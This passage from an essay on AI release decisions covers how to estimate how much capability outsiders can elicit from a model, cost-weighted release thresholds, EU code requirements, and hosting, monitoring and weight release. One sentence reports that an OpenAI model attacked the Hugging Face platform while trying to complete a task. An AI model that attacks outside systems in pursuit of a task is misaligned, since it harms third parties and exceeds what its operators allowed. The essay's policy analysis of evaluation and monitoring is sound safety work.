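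More time for evaluation would help, but no developer can delay every release until its staff have worked on the model for as long as the public will. The EU code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. In 20 days, five people working eight hours a day would put in 800 hours. If 1,000 hobbyists each spent ten hours a month for six months, they would put in 60,000 hours, or 75 times as much. Many of them would repeat each other's ideas, so the real difference would be smaller.

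Testing more often doesn't solve this either. Anthropic once required a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model's training, and found that this led its teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. In 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. A developer might do better to run a small check each month with the best new public scaffold or prompt, and to run the full search over layouts only when that check finds a large gain.

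The 7 points for new methods are mostly a guess. Three earlier models are too few to show how large the gap can get, and perhaps none of them had a jump like the one Naptime's scaffold produced. The track record is also biased toward gaps that people publicized, because the evaluator needs to know what outsiders achieved, and some will not share their results. It is still a better starting point than a number chosen without data.

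Too large a margin can also do harm, because it overestimates the risk. If the level of concern had been 75%, a ceiling of 78% would have counted against releasing the knitting model, although no run had scored above 64%. Users would lose a useful model, and the developer might spend money on safeguards against something nobody could do.

How much caution is worthwhile depends on the cost of each mistake. If wrongly releasing a model is k times as costly as wrongly holding it back, the developer should hold it back when the probability that somebody will exceed the dangerous level is greater than

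1 / (k + 1).

If wrongly releasing the model would be 19 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, the cutoff is a 5% risk. If it would be 999 times as bad, as it might be for a model that could help with a pandemic virus, the cutoff is 0.1%. Evaluators can't currently tell a 5% risk from a 0.1% risk by looking at a few earlier models. For the worst harms, the release decision may therefore have to depend on safeguards that work even if small actors elicit more capability than the estimated ceiling.

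OpenAI faced this choice in 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level in hacking. It paused internal work on the model until stricter security was in place. After more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and reported this on September 1 in *Path to Astra*.

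In this case, waiting for proof would have meant another 25 days of work on a dangerous model under weaker security. But the caution had drawbacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on August 18, Astra work was still paused and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. Some of this would have happened anyway, because another OpenAI model had attacked the Hugging Face platform in July while trying to complete a task. One correct alarm also doesn't show how often such alarms will be false.

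### Hosted models and released weights

The developer of a hosted model can still act if a ceiling turns out to be too low. Suppose that three months after the knitting test, somebody publishes a scaffold that raises the model's score to 83%. The developer can test the scaffold and then restrict access. It can also start by releasing the model to a small group of vetted users, and admit more people only if that group finds little that the evaluator missed.

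The EU code builds on this by requiring developers to update their risk report if they have reason to think the case for release no longer holds, for example because testing methods have improved substantially. For their most capable models, they must generally update it at least every six months. They must also give independent evaluators access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe. These evaluators could try layouts that the developer's team never considered.

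Hosting has its own weakness, because the developer keeps changing the product. A new tool or a longer memory may raise performance more than any hobbyist could, as OpenAI's two settings did on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Under the code, if a deliberate change undermines the case for release, the developer must finish a new assessment before offering the changed model.

Monitoring provides a second line of defense. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors its frontier models across most internal and external uses and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. If its monitoring detects attacks in progress, a developer can accept somewhat more uncertainty about the most capability that small actors could elicit.

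None of this works once people have downloaded the weights, even if the European Commission asks for a recall. If new methods added 7 points to the estimate for the knitting model every six months, it would rise from 78% to 85% after a year, above the level of concern, and to 99% after two years. Progress would probably slow before then, but the evaluator could not promise that.

A developer can reduce this uncertainty by hosting the model before releasing the weights. The EU code lists delayed release of the weights as an example of a safeguard. If the developer sold access to fine-tuning for six months, it would see what many outsiders can do with the model while it could still intervene. It would not see everything, because the service would offer only some of the possible training methods.

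The alternative is to measure how much a release adds to what people can already download, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. Google also considers what other public models can do when it judges the remaining risk. What a release adds is easier to estimate than how good the model could ever become, and an old model matters less once better ones are freely available. But the comparison is only fair if the evaluator elicits the other models' capabilities equally well. Small increases can also add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the best available score by two points, each developer can call its contribution minor, even though the total increase is 20 points.
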